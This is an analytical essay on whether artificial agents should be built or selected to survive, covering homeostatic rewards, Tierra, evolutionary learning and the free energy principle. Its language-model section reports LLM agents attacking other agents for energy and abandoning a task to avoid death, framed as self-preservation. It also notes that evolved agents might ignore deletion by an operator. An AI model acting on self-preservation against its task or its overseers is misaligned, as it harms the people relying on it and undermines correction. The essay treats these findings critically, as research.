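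Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared maximum occupancy with a reward of 1 per step alive. In one test, a simulated mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it around an obstacle. They added random actions to the survival-rewarded mouse until it lived as long, on average, as the maximum occupancy mouse. The maximum occupancy mouse led the cat around the obstacle in both directions about equally often, then ate while the food was unguarded. The survival-rewarded mouse stayed closer to the food, and up to 90 per cent of its circuits were clockwise. The maximum occupancy mouse ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught to eat when it was close to starving.

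Other bodies showed the same contrast. In one test, a cart had a pole hinged to it, and a run ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the edge. The survival-rewarded cart kept its pole nearly upright, as far as possible from failure, while the maximum occupancy cart swung its pole from side to side. A simulated four-legged robot spent long periods barely moving under the survival reward, but walked, jumped and spun under maximum occupancy. When given an energy reserve and a food source, the maximum occupancy robot went straight to the food and then wandered off in varied directions.

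Seeking variety can also trap an agent. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one room of a four-room world noisy, so that every action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring spot. Agents with a larger β, which gives more weight to unpredictable results, spent more time in the noisy room. Agents with a longer time horizon spent less time in it, since they could not reliably get food there.

*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, compares the approaches in a world of 25 squares. Two food sources sit in opposite corners, eight moves apart. Each source fills and empties at random, and the agent can tell whether it holds food only by standing on it. The agent uses one unit of energy per step, can store 30 and gains 15 from a meal. The maximum occupancy agent varied its actions and travelled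 between the two sources when it had more than about 15 units, and headed for food with little variation when it had less.

Its main rival used *active inference*, in which an agent acts to make its preferred states likely and to reduce its uncertainty. The only preference Mylonas and Moreno-Bote gave it was to avoid running out of energy. They also set how random its actions were, which largely determined how it behaved. The least random version spent 99.8 per cent of its time standing on one food source and survived for 4,883 steps on average, compared with 539 for the most random version. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had already proved that, in a predictable world with discounting, such an agent is equivalent to one that receives a reward of 1 for each step it stays alive, so it is not surprising that the least random version stayed on the food source.

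At the setting where the two agents lived about equally long, the maximum occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps, and the active inference agent made 3.8. The maximum occupancy agent spent 26 per cent of its time on a food source, compared with 41 per cent for the other. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that maximum occupancy achieves survival and exploration together, whereas active inference trades one for the other. Their conclusion is fair at equal lifespans, but that setting is near the short-lived end of the range, and a designer who cares only about survival would choose the agent that never leaves its food. Maximum occupancy also has a parameter to tune, the discount factor, although they say it has none. They fixed it at 0.99 for both agents, and the example of the corner and the room shows how much can depend on it.

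The empowerment agent also stayed near one source. It looked only five steps ahead, too few to reach the other source. Looking further would have taken too much computation, because five actions give 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 10 million of ten. In the earlier four-room world, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues had found that an empowerment agent moved back and forth between the middle of a room, where it could reach many places, and the food, which it approached when its energy was low.

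The penalty for being dead also has to be the right size. When Mylonas and Moreno-Bote set it to zero, all but the least random active inference agents rated near-starvation above a full store, and the objective rewarded them for starving. When they set it to about 1,382, the value that matched the agent's stated preferences, the agent lived much longer but did very little else. They chose 100 for the main comparison because the agent then both survived and explored. This is a reasonable choice for studying behaviour, but it means the designers decided how strongly the objective favoured survival.

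The failures are alike in that an agent rewarded only for survival gains nothing by learning about a second source of food once it has found a safe one. It will in effect hoard the first source, because staying there after its store is full carries no penalty. A set point would at least penalize overeating. If the source dried up permanently, the agent would know little about where else to go, despite its long life there.

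An agent that is running low sometimes needs to explore more instead of becoming more cautious. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) describes one design in which an agent's behaviour becomes less random as its internal condition worsens, and another in which it becomes more random. Both have counterparts in biology. Becoming less random works in the 25-square world because the agent knows where food may appear, but a starving agent without that knowledge would have to search.

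### Does mortality improve generalisation?

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) makes a much larger claim. Current systems often fail when conditions differ from those of their training, and the paper argues that agents that can be damaged and can die would do better. On its account, an agent that will drift towards death unless it acts needs to keep itself in working order. To do so for a long time in a world full of unknowns, it has to keep many options open, which the paper formalises as maximising empowerment over a long horizon. To keep them open, it must learn how the world works, including how its own body can fail, and this knowledge carries over to new situations better than habits tied to one task.

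Designers usually protect an agent's sensors, motors and learning process from its environment. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that this keeps the agent safe but also prevents the environment from ever changing it very deeply. People go through periods in which experience changes them a great deal, and the researchers suspect that this flexibility always carries a risk of being changed for the worse.

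The argument's best-measured claim is that agents behave differently when death is near. The mouse, the four-legged robot and the agent in the 25-square world all became more purposeful as their energy fell. But for the mouse and the 25-square world, the researchers computed the best policy from a complete description of the environment. Those agents learned nothing, and the researchers never tested a policy outside the environment it was computed for. Adjusting to its own energy level is useful to an agent, but it isn't evidence that the agent can generalise to new environments.

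Christov-Moore and colleagues also cite *Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022), which comes closer because it measures how a system copes with change. A small neural network learned to classify handwritten digits while the experimenters kept swapping the labels of pairs of digits, so that every 0 might be labelled "9", for instance. The digits also affected the network's *learning rate*, which controls how strongly each example changes it. Low digits could reduce the rate and high digits could raise it. At intervals, for example every 100 images, the network could accept or reject the current digit's effect. It chose by simulating itself with and without the change on recent images and comparing the accuracy.

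Man and colleagues compared the homeostatic network with one whose learning rate was constant and one whose rate varied at random, running each 20 times. The constant-rate network did slightly better than the homeostatic one with no swaps, and still did so with up to about ten swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one for every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network continued to improve. When periods of frequent swaps alternated with calmer ones, the homeostatic network raised its learning rate during the frequent swaps but was slow to lower it afterward, which may have made it somewhat less accurate in the calmer periods.

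The advantage under rapid change is large, but vulnerability may not have produced it. The network cannot die. In the published pseudocode, its reading of a digit determines whether it tries a higher or a lower learning rate, and it adopts the new rate only if accuracy on recent images improves, so misreading a digit does it no direct harm. A network that tried slightly higher and lower rates at regular intervals might do just as well, and so might one with a constant rate chosen for a fast-changing world. Man and colleagues tested neither alternative, and acknowledge that they did not compare their method with Adam, a standard technique that automatically adapts the size of its learning steps.

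Yoshida's experiment with food dispensers provides similar evidence. His better agents adapted when the food moved, but it moved in the same way during training and testing. The agents that failed needed food just as much, so the difference came from what the agents could observe. Yoshida's agents were also not mortal in the sense used by Christov-Moore and colleagues, who define a mortal agent as one that no outside reset can bring back. After dying, each agent began a new run with its learning intact.

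The middle step of the argument, from long-horizon empowerment to a better understanding of the world, remains a hypothesis. *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* discusses how such understanding might arise from homeostasis, and Candia-Rivera expects internal regulation to help agents generalise, but neither reports measuring such an effect. The empowerment agent in the 25-square world did not visit the second food source systematically. This is weak evidence against a claim about long horizons, because the agent's horizon was short, but the computation that longer horizons require is itself an obstacle. Christov-Moore and colleagues say their proposal could also be explored with maximum occupancy or free-energy minimisation. The choice between these two objectives could decide whether the agent learns anything general, because in the 2026 comparison one produced an agent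 that ranged across its world and the other an agent that mostly stayed beside its food.

None of these experiments tests this directly. A direct test would train agents with the same body, senses and learning method, make damage last for only some of them, and then put them all in new environments.

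## What happens when survival is the rule of selection instead of the reward?

Researchers in *artificial life*, the study of lifelike processes in computers and other artificial media, often give their agents no reward for surviving. They fill a simulated world with programs that can starve, fall prey to others or lose their place in memory, and let the survivors leave copies. This selection favors programs that survive, so none needs an instruction to do so.

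*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) gives one reason for working this way. A permanent objective set by the modeller directs what the agents do, and the result may not suit conditions the modeller did not expect. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) went further by removing learning too, in a study of how the size of the world and of the population affects agents with small neural networks and no rewards. Aaron Walsman, one of the researchers, explains in the Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation".

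### Tierra and its parasites

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory holds programs that copy themselves. The biologist Thomas Ray wrote the first program by hand. It was 80 instructions long and did nothing except reproduce. It found the markers at its beginning and end, subtracted their addresses to get its length, reserved a block of memory that size, copied itself into the block and set the copy running.

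The memory had room for 60,000 instructions. When it was about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, roughly from oldest to newest, although programs that made errors moved up the queue. The simulator also flipped bits at random, including about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that a program copied.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. A single flipped bit could produce one, by turning the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lacked the copying routine and could not reproduce alone. But Tierra only stopped programs from writing over each other, so the offspring could still run a neighbour's copying routine. Where conditions favoured small programs, parasites outcompeted their hosts while hosts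 were plentiful. When hosts became scarce, most parasites were too far from a copying routine, made errors and died, and the hosts recovered.

Some hosts then evolved resistance, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved to overcome it. Ray also found hyper-parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's code, the code reset the parasite's processor to copy the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. The hyper-parasites' descendants included programs that could reproduce only next to others of their kind, and then "cheaters" of 27 instructions that lodged between two neighbours and took over the processor as it passed from one to the other.

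Tierra selected programs for being copied, which did not require them to be self-sufficient. The 45-instruction parasite succeeded although it had lost an ability that its ancestor needed to exist. Selection did not protect the population either. In two long runs, the programs grew about ten times longer while the mutation rate stayed the same. Longer programs collect more errors each time they reproduce, and Ray thinks that eventually hardly any could produce a working copy. Both communities died out, although each increase in length had presumably been an advantage at the time.

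Ray considers this kind of selection more creative than the usual kind, in which a simulator scores each candidate, because his programs could discover ways of succeeding that nobody had defined. But he still influenced what succeeded by choosing the rules of the world, somewhat as other researchers do by choosing a reward. When every program got the same processor time regardless of its length, small programs had the advantage and parasites multiplied. When he favoured large programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

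### An inherited sense of better and worse

Tierra's programs did not learn. In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) asked whether an agent could learn when natural selection was the only feedback. Their agents lived on a grid with walls, plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to shelter in. Each agent inherited two small neural networks: an *action network* that turned what the agent sensed into a move, and an *evaluation network* that turned the same input into a single number rating how good the present situation was.

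The evaluation network stayed fixed for life, and the agent used it to train the action network. Writing xₜ for what the agent senses at step t and E for the rating, the learning signal is

rₜ = E(xₜ) − E(xₜ₋₁)

Learning makes a move more likely in similar circumstances if the rating rises after it, and less likely if the rating falls. Homeostatic reward also depends on improvement, but a programmer supplies its set points. Here E, the network that produces the ratings, comes from mutation and inheritance. Suppose one agent inherits a network that gives higher ratings when plants are close. It learns to walk towards plants, eats, and passes the network on. Another agent inherits a network that gives higher ratings when carnivores are close, so it learns just as efficiently to walk towards them and leaves few offspring.

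Ackley and Littman compared agents that had both evolution and learning with four other groups: evolution alone, learning alone, fixed random networks, and random movement. They found that populations with both evolution and learning lasted until the end of the simulation more often than populations with only one. But in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) say that Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests and left out many of the settings. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the experiment and ran it 4,000 times for each group. A run ended when the last agent died, or after 2,000 steps.

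| Agents | Mean survival of the population, in steps | Runs that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2.3% |

Combining evolution and learning again gave the best result, but evolution added only about 60 steps to the result of learning alone, and evolution without learning did worse than moving at random. The 2,000-step cap may partly explain this. An agent with a full store of energy can make 333 moves without eating, so the cap may not allow enough generations for evolution to do much. The design of the controller mattered more. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, the mean rose to 1,277 steps with both evolution and learning. With learning alone it was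 1,149, still higher than for the neural agents with both.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe each agent as maximising its expected lifespan, as if it received a constant reward for every step alive. This fairly describes what selection favours, but the learning rule contains no such reward. Suppose an agent inherited an evaluation network that rated being alive highly and ignored everything else. Under this learning rule, its rating would be the same at every step, so rₜ would always be zero and the agent would never learn. An agent that rated nearby plants highly would probably outlive it.

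### Why the best reward can differ from the goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this observation into a general definition. A *fitness function*, F, gives a score to an agent's whole history, h, and stands for whatever evolution or a designer ultimately wants. The agent itself learns from a reward function, r. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest fitness, averaged over the environments the agent might have to live in:

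r* = argmax E[F(h)]

E is the average, h is the history that results when the agent learns from r, and argmax picks the r with the highest average. The definition does not require r* to resemble F.

In one of their experiments, an agent lived on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved its hunger for one step, and every step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing. But an agent that was thirsty could not eat, and after a drink it had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The corners that held the food and water varied from one agent to the next, so each had to learn their location for itself. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

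| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent's reward was 0.04 lower if it was also thirsty, although thirst did not count toward fitness. (Agents were so rarely free of hunger that the bottom row is weak evidence about thirst.) Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst, and 0.04 was about the best penalty. When the penalty was much larger, agents drank plenty but ate too rarely.

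An agent rewarded only for being fed could in principle learn that drinking helps it get fed. The learning method in the experiment eventually finds the best policy, but the agent had a limited life and had to learn this by trial and error. The penalty for thirst gave it useful feedback much sooner. So the advantage of a reward that differs from the fitness function comes from limits on the agent's time and ability to learn. An agent that could foresee all the consequences of its actions would gain little from the penalty, and might do about as well with fitness itself as its reward.

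A second experiment separated reward from fitness more sharply. Food appeared only in the second half of each agent's 20,000-step life, inside closed boxes. Under the best reward function, a hungry agent received a reward of -0.01 while a box was half open and -0.05 otherwise, so it learned to open boxes in the first 10,000 steps, when they were all empty. This would probably have looked like play to an observer, but it meant that the agent already knew how to get the food when it appeared.

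If lifespan replaces fitness in the definition, the best reward may concern food, water and boxes, with no term for survival. Selection for survival may therefore produce agents that do not value survival itself but have narrower preferences that kept their ancestors alive. Those preferences can be out of date. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function aligned with evolution when maximising it also maximises fitness, and argues that evolution produces this alignment slowly and never reaches a fixed end point. An agent descended from plant-eaters would keep approaching plants after they became poisonous. It might also ignore an operator who was about to delete it, if its ancestors had never faced anything similar.

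Selection could still produce a more general concern with survival. If threats varied so much that no fixed set of preferences covered them, an agent that could recognise a new danger and plan around it might outlast the others. None of the agents in these experiments could plan like that, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen.

### Language models in a world with energy

Large language models learn to predict text and are then trained as assistants. Their developers do not usually reward them for staying alive or breed them from survivors, but the models might act to survive anyway. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight models in a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather resources on a grid. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

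The grid had 30 by 30 squares. An agent spent 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, gained 50 from an energy source, and died when it ran out. It could give energy to others, kill them and take theirs, or spend 150 units on an offspring. The instructions listed these rules and actions but set no goal. The agents still looked for and collected energy. When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced, and their number grew exponentially over 200 steps. Masumori and Ikegami tested only this model for reproduction because such growth made the runs expensive. In a larger group, agents running on GPT-4o often shared energy and occasionally attacked each other.

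Masumori and Ikegami then put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no energy sources. In some trials they added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told a single agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. Either the path was safe, or the agent had to cross a poison zone after a warning that stepping on it meant dying soon.

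| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Followed the treasure instruction, safe path | Followed it through poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
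| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of the ordinary two-agent trials, even though it was close to starving. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but the results don't fit that conclusion well. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models, never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The samples also seem tiny, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one when a sentence about the game was added. A gap that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time even if the sentence had no effect.

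The treasure test gives more consistent results, since three models went from full compliance to one third when the path became deadly. Masumori and Ikegami take this as self-preservation overriding the task. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead, but they advanced only about 6.7 squares on average through the poison, compared with 12.7 to 14 on the safe path to the same treasure, so they seem to have died on the way. If so, the agents that refused lost nothing by it, because they would have died before reaching the treasure. They may have been avoiding death for its own sake, or recognised that the attempt was hopeless. A better test would use a poison slow enough for the agent to collect the treasure before dying. An agent that still refused would be putting its survival above the task, as the delivery robot rewarded for survival does when it leaves the last parcel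 undelivered.

### Drive or imitation?

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the behaviour comes from human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive. They also describe some of it as evidence of "genuine survival instincts". Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees that language models absorb human values from text, but argues that they have no drive to preserve themselves, because their goals come from users' prompts.

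The instructions didn't tell the agents to survive, but they contained strong hints. According to the instructions, an agent without energy would "die", and killing was one way to get more energy. They also asked each agent to describe its thoughts and feelings. Each agent saw a record of its descendants and how many steps it had survived. A model trained on human stories could easily continue this as the story of a starving character. Running out of energy endangered only that character, because the model producing its words would run just as well after the character died.

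Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o attacked less in the game version because its aggression in the ordinary version was a real response to danger. On the evidence from these tests, imitation is the more likely explanation, because the energy rules were the same in both versions and the added sentence only gave the model a different role. Gemini 2.5 Pro's unchanged attack rate fits a stable drive better, but it is based on only three attacks in each condition.

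The behaviour could still do harm. A model imitating a character afraid of dying may abandon a real task or attack a real system if it has the tools, and shutdown tests on language models raise the same concern. But if the behaviour depends on the role, changing the instructions may remove it in one setting and bring it back in another, so a test in a single setting is a poor guide to how the model will behave in others.

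### Agents that have to earn their keep

Masumori and Ikegami also see survival pressure as a possible way to make artificial agents behave well. They propose an economy in which agents that act in line with society's values get resources and support, and the rest do not survive. They expect this to adapt to social change better than rules imposed from above, which developers have to keep revising.

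A software agent that had to earn money for its own computing time would be in roughly this position. Customers would decide which agents kept running, and this selection would work even on agents that did not value their own survival. But it would favour anything that brought in more money than it cost, including good service, deceiving customers and living off another agent's work. In Tierra, parasites evolved because the rules let programs run each other's code. In an economy of agents, people would need to keep finding and closing such loopholes as the agents changed, which would bring back much of the supervision that the proposal was supposed to replace.

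## Does the free energy principle show that whatever persists values its own persistence?

The agents in the previous experiments survived because of a reward, a process of selection or, with the language models, something in their training and instructions. The *free energy principle*, which the British neuroscientist Karl Friston began to develop in the 2000s, seems to make all of these unnecessary. According to the principle, any system that persists behaves as if it were minimising an upper bound on *surprise*, a measure of how improbable its condition is. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) ask, "if things exist, what must they do?", whereas many theories in biology try to explain what things must do in order to exist. If the answer included valuing their own existence, any artificial agent that persisted would have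 values even if nobody had given it any.

### From persistence to low surprise

Suppose a biologist checks a lizard's skin every minute for a month and finds it warm 76 per cent of the time and cold the rest. The lizard's body could also be frozen solid or on fire, but the lizard would not survive that for long. A system that persists stays within a small subset of its possible states and tends to return to them when disturbed.

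The biologist's record gives the lizard's long-run distribution, p, the share of time it spends in each state. The surprise of a state x is −ln p(x), so warm skin has a surprise of 0.27 and cold skin a surprise of 1.43. Surprise here measures how rare a state is and doesn't involve astonishment, so the states of a stone have it too.

Friston and colleagues then consider how such a system moves. They treat the rate at which its state changes as the sum of a regular tendency, f(x), and random disturbances, ω:

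dx/dt = f(x) + ω

The disturbances keep scattering the system, so if p stays the same, the regular tendency must on balance carry the system back from improbable states to probable ones. Apart from a correction term, this tendency has two components, one that leads directly towards lower surprise and one that circles among equally probable states. A pendulum in a draughty room has both. Friction brings it towards rest, while its swing converts height into speed and back. So an observer can describe anything that persists, including the pendulum, as keeping its surprise low. Friston and colleagues themselves call the principle "(almost) tautological".

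The argument depends on the period over which p is measured. Over a long enough period, a lizard's most probable state is being dead. Friston and colleagues therefore require only that p stay constant over the timescale on which the thing exists. This is easier to accept for an adult lizard's temperature than for a tadpole turning into a frog.

### The Markov blanket and free energy

To apply this to an agent, an observer has to separate the agent from its surroundings using a *Markov blanket*. This is a set of states which, once known, leaves the internal and external states with no further information about each other. The blanket consists of *sensory* states, which the internal states do not directly influence, and *active* states, which the external states do not directly influence. In a single cell, the sensory states might be those of the membrane's surface, and the active states those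 of the protein filaments beneath it that move the cell.

The lizard's brain has access to the temperature of its skin but not to the sun. *Variational free energy*, F, connects the two:

F = Σ q(η) ln [q(η) / p(η, s)] = −ln p(s) + D[q(η) ‖ p(η | s)]

Here s is the sensory state, η is the external state, and q is the estimate of η that the internal states encode. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far q is from the correct probabilities of η given s. D is never negative, so free energy is at least as large as the surprise, −ln p(s), and equals the surprise when q is correct.

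Suppose the lizard is in the sun 80 per cent of the time. Its skin is warm 90 per cent of the time in the sun and 20 per cent of the time in the shade, so it is warm 76 per cent of the time overall. If its skin turns cold, the chance that it is still in the sun is, by Bayes' rule, 0.08/0.24, or one third.

| Skin | Estimated chance of being in the sun | Free energy | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 80% (not yet updated) | 1.89 | 1.43 |
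| Cold | 33% (correct) | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Warm, after moving | 95% (correct) | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Perception lowers free energy from 1.89 to 1.43 by correcting the estimate. Free energy can't fall further while the skin stays cold, so the lizard has to act to reduce it more. Moving to a sunnier spot reduces free energy by lowering the surprise itself.

In the general derivation, however, Friston and colleagues define q as the correct distribution, so the divergence is zero by definition and free energy is just surprise. They ask whether talk of inference is therefore "just teleological window-dressing". They answer that the most likely path of such a system is also the path that a Bayesian filter would compute. Bayesian filters are a standard engineering method for tracking something hidden through noisy measurements. That match would be a good reason to say that the system's internal states carry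 estimates of its surroundings, but not that the system prefers some surroundings to others.

### Preferences written as expectations

*Active inference*, the method that uses free energy to choose actions, needs preferences. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) explains how it includes them. The agent has a model of how its actions lead to observations, and a *desired distribution*, written here as p*, that gives high probability to the observations it should aim for. A robot that should keep its battery charged gets a p* in which charging is very likely, and it acts to make its observations match p*.

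Because the agent has not yet made its future observations, it rates each possible action, a, by its *expected free energy*:

G(a) = −E[ln p*(o)] − I(o; η)

The agent favours actions with low G. E is the average over the observations, o, that the agent predicts. The first term, the goal-seeking part, is small when the agent prefers those observations. The second term is the information-seeking part. I is the mutual information between the observation and the hidden state of the world, so an action scores better if the agent expects to learn from it.

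Suppose a robot can choose among four places to stop. One charger always works. Another has a loose contact and works half the time at random. A third is unfamiliar and is equally likely to be in perfect order or permanently dead. The fourth place has no charger at all. The results depend on the probability that p* gives to charging:

| Place | G if p*(charging) = 0.9 | G if p*(charging) = 0.5 | G if p*(charging) = 0.1 |
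|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable charger | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Loose contact | 1.20 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| Unfamiliar charger | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| No charger | 2.30 | 0.69 | 0.11 |

With p* at 0.9, the robot goes to the reliable charger. If that one is occupied, it tries the unfamiliar charger before the one with the loose contact. Both have the same chance of working, but the robot tries the unfamiliar one first because a single visit will show whether it works. This behaviour is sensible and needs no separate reward for curiosity. But with p* at 0.1, the same formula takes the robot to the place with no charger, where its battery runs down, and nothing in the mathematics makes 0.9 a better choice than 0.1.

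The formula also gives an odd result even when p* is 0.9. If the unfamiliar charger had a 90 per cent chance of working, its G would be 0, and the robot would choose it over the reliable one. Gottwald and Braun explain that this version of active inference selects actions to match the desired distribution rather than to reach the most desired outcome, as long as observations are not too ambiguous.

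They also find that first principles do not determine how to combine p* with the agent's model of the world. Researchers have proposed several methods, which produce very different behaviour even in simple grid worlds. In the most popular one, action and perception in practice minimise two different free energies, which weakens the claim that a single quantity governs both. Another multiplies p* directly into the model. In that method ln p* acts exactly as a reward, so choosing p* amounts to choosing a reward function expressed as probabilities.

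### Homeostatic drive as surprise

The drive in homeostatic reinforcement learning can be written in the same terms. Let p(H) be the probability of each internal state, H, and define the drive as

D(H) = −ln p(H)

The reward for moving from one state to the next, which is the fall in drive, then becomes ln [p(Hₜ₊₁)/p(Hₜ)]. The agent gets a positive reward whenever it moves to a more probable internal state, and by the theorem of Keramati and Gutkin, maximising this reward minimises its discounted surprise. If p is a bell curve around the set point H* with standard deviation σ, the drive for one variable is

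D(H) = (H − H*)²/2σ² + a constant

This removes one difficulty with the original drive, which was 40 for the delivery robot both at a harmless 30 per cent charge and at a ruinous 80 °C. Suppose the robot's charge averages 70 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 points, and its temperature averages 40 °C with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. Without the constant, the drive is now 2 for the low battery and 8 for the hot motor, and measuring temperature in Fahrenheit changes neither figure.

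The designer can choose σ for each variable, along with the set point H*, in which case surprise is a convenient notation for the designer's priorities. Or the robot can estimate both from its own history. But a badly run robot that spends most of its time at 75 °C would then have a set point close to the temperature that destroys it. A system's usual state is a good guide to what it needs only if something else has already been keeping it healthy.

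### The dark room

The best-known objection to the principle is the *dark-room problem*, which surprise-minimising agents also face in static environments. An animal could keep its surprise low by staying in a dark, silent room, but it would starve, and real animals don't do this.

Friston and other defenders reply that surprise is relative to the animal's own model. A lizard that expects warm skin 76 per cent of the time would have a surprise of 1.43 at every moment in a cold burrow and 0.27 in the sun, so it would leave the burrow. A hungry animal in an empty room would grow hungrier, and so get further from the well-fed state it expects. A cave fish expects darkness, so the dark room is the right place for it.

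This reply answers the objection only if the expectations are fixed. Suppose the lizard instead keeps revising p from recent experience, as the agents trained with surprise minimisation did. After 99 cold readings out of 100, cold skin has a surprise of 0.01 and warm skin has a surprise of 4.6, so the lizard should now avoid sunshine. For the reply to work, something, presumably evolution, must have given the animal an expectation of warmth and food that experience cannot easily undo.

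An expectation of that kind is a preference rather than a prediction. A person lost in the mountains in winter may correctly predict that the night will be freezing and still do everything possible to get warm. To explain this, the theory needs one distribution for what the person thinks will happen and another, representing preferences, for the conditions the person acts to bring about.

### From description to value

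Friston and colleagues treat low surprise as high value when they compare the principle with reinforcement learning and economics, reasoning that a creature's probable states are its characteristic ones. Chronic pain is a problem for this view, because a person may be in pain nearly all the time and most value the few hours without it. Similarly, a Pacific salmon spawns only once, at the end of its life, so spawning is among its rarest states.

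A defender could say that the relevant probabilities belong to whole lives rather than single moments. Swimming upstream is characteristic of a salmon's life, while constant pain is not characteristic of a human one. That account seems better, but it judges the individual by the standard of its kind. It also implies that whatever is normal for the kind is good for its members, including a disease that nearly all of them have. Value judgments have to allow for a creature being mistaken about the worth of what it does most reliably, and it's hard to see how either version could allow for that.

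Friston and colleagues' comparison with physics also suggests that a system can fit the free energy principle without valuing its own persistence. They liken the principle to Hamilton's principle of least action, which lets a physicist calculate the path of a thrown ball by finding the path for which a quantity called the action is stationary, often its minimum. This doesn't imply that the ball wants to minimize the action. Friston and colleagues say that the free energy principle, like Hamilton's, is a general description that observation cannot itself refute, although a particular model of a particular animal can turn out to be wrong.

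A stone lasts without doing anything because its bonds are strong, and a pendulum returns to rest by the same motion every time. A lizard, by contrast, has to keep taking in energy, can reach warmth by many routes, and dies if it fails. *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics* (Friston, 2019) accordingly distinguishes inert things from autonomous ones, whose internal states matter for what they do. The 2022 version applies the principle straightforwardly only to systems with more internal states and more active states than sensory ones, which means large systems with a fairly complicated interior.

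These restrictions make the principle more plausible as an account of inference, but they still don't distinguish the things that have something at stake. Friston's demonstration of inference uses a simulated soup of interacting Lorenz systems, sets of three equations that originally came from a model of convection. These systems can track their surroundings in the required sense, yet it would be strange to say that anything matters to them. The mathematics is also symmetrical, and Friston and colleagues note that one could swap the labels of inside and outside and describe the surroundings as tracking the agent. If keeping free energy low amounted to valuing, there would be as much reason to attribute values to the rocks and air around the lizard as to the lizard itself.

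Another difficulty is that Markov blankets occur at every scale. Friston's examples include the parts of a cell, the brains of commuters, a city and a planet, with no scale privileged over the others. One of these things may be able to persist only if another ends, as when a body destroys its own infected cells. Knowing that surprise is low at each level doesn't determine whose persistence should count when they conflict.

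### How widely do the assumptions hold?

The argument so far has granted that the principle applies to whatever persists. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues tested this assumption in about the simplest systems that could meet the principle's conditions. The systems were linear, with random noise and only weak influences between their parts, so the researchers could calculate the answers exactly or approximate them closely.

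They found that Markov blankets are rarer than they seem, even among systems whose inside and outside influence each other only through the senses and actions. The lizard's skin temperature an hour ago may have affected both its brain and, through its movements, the ground beneath it. That earlier temperature can't be recovered from the current one, so brain and ground can remain correlated even when the present state of the blanket is known. In the linear systems, inside and outside were exactly independent given the blanket only for particular arrangements or when several terms happened to cancel.

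The derivation at that time also required that the circulating component of the motion not link the inside, the blanket and the outside. Aguilera and colleagues found that this essentially required each part to influence its neighbours exactly as strongly as they influenced it. Organisms do not meet this condition. A lizard, for example, depends on the sun but has no effect on it.

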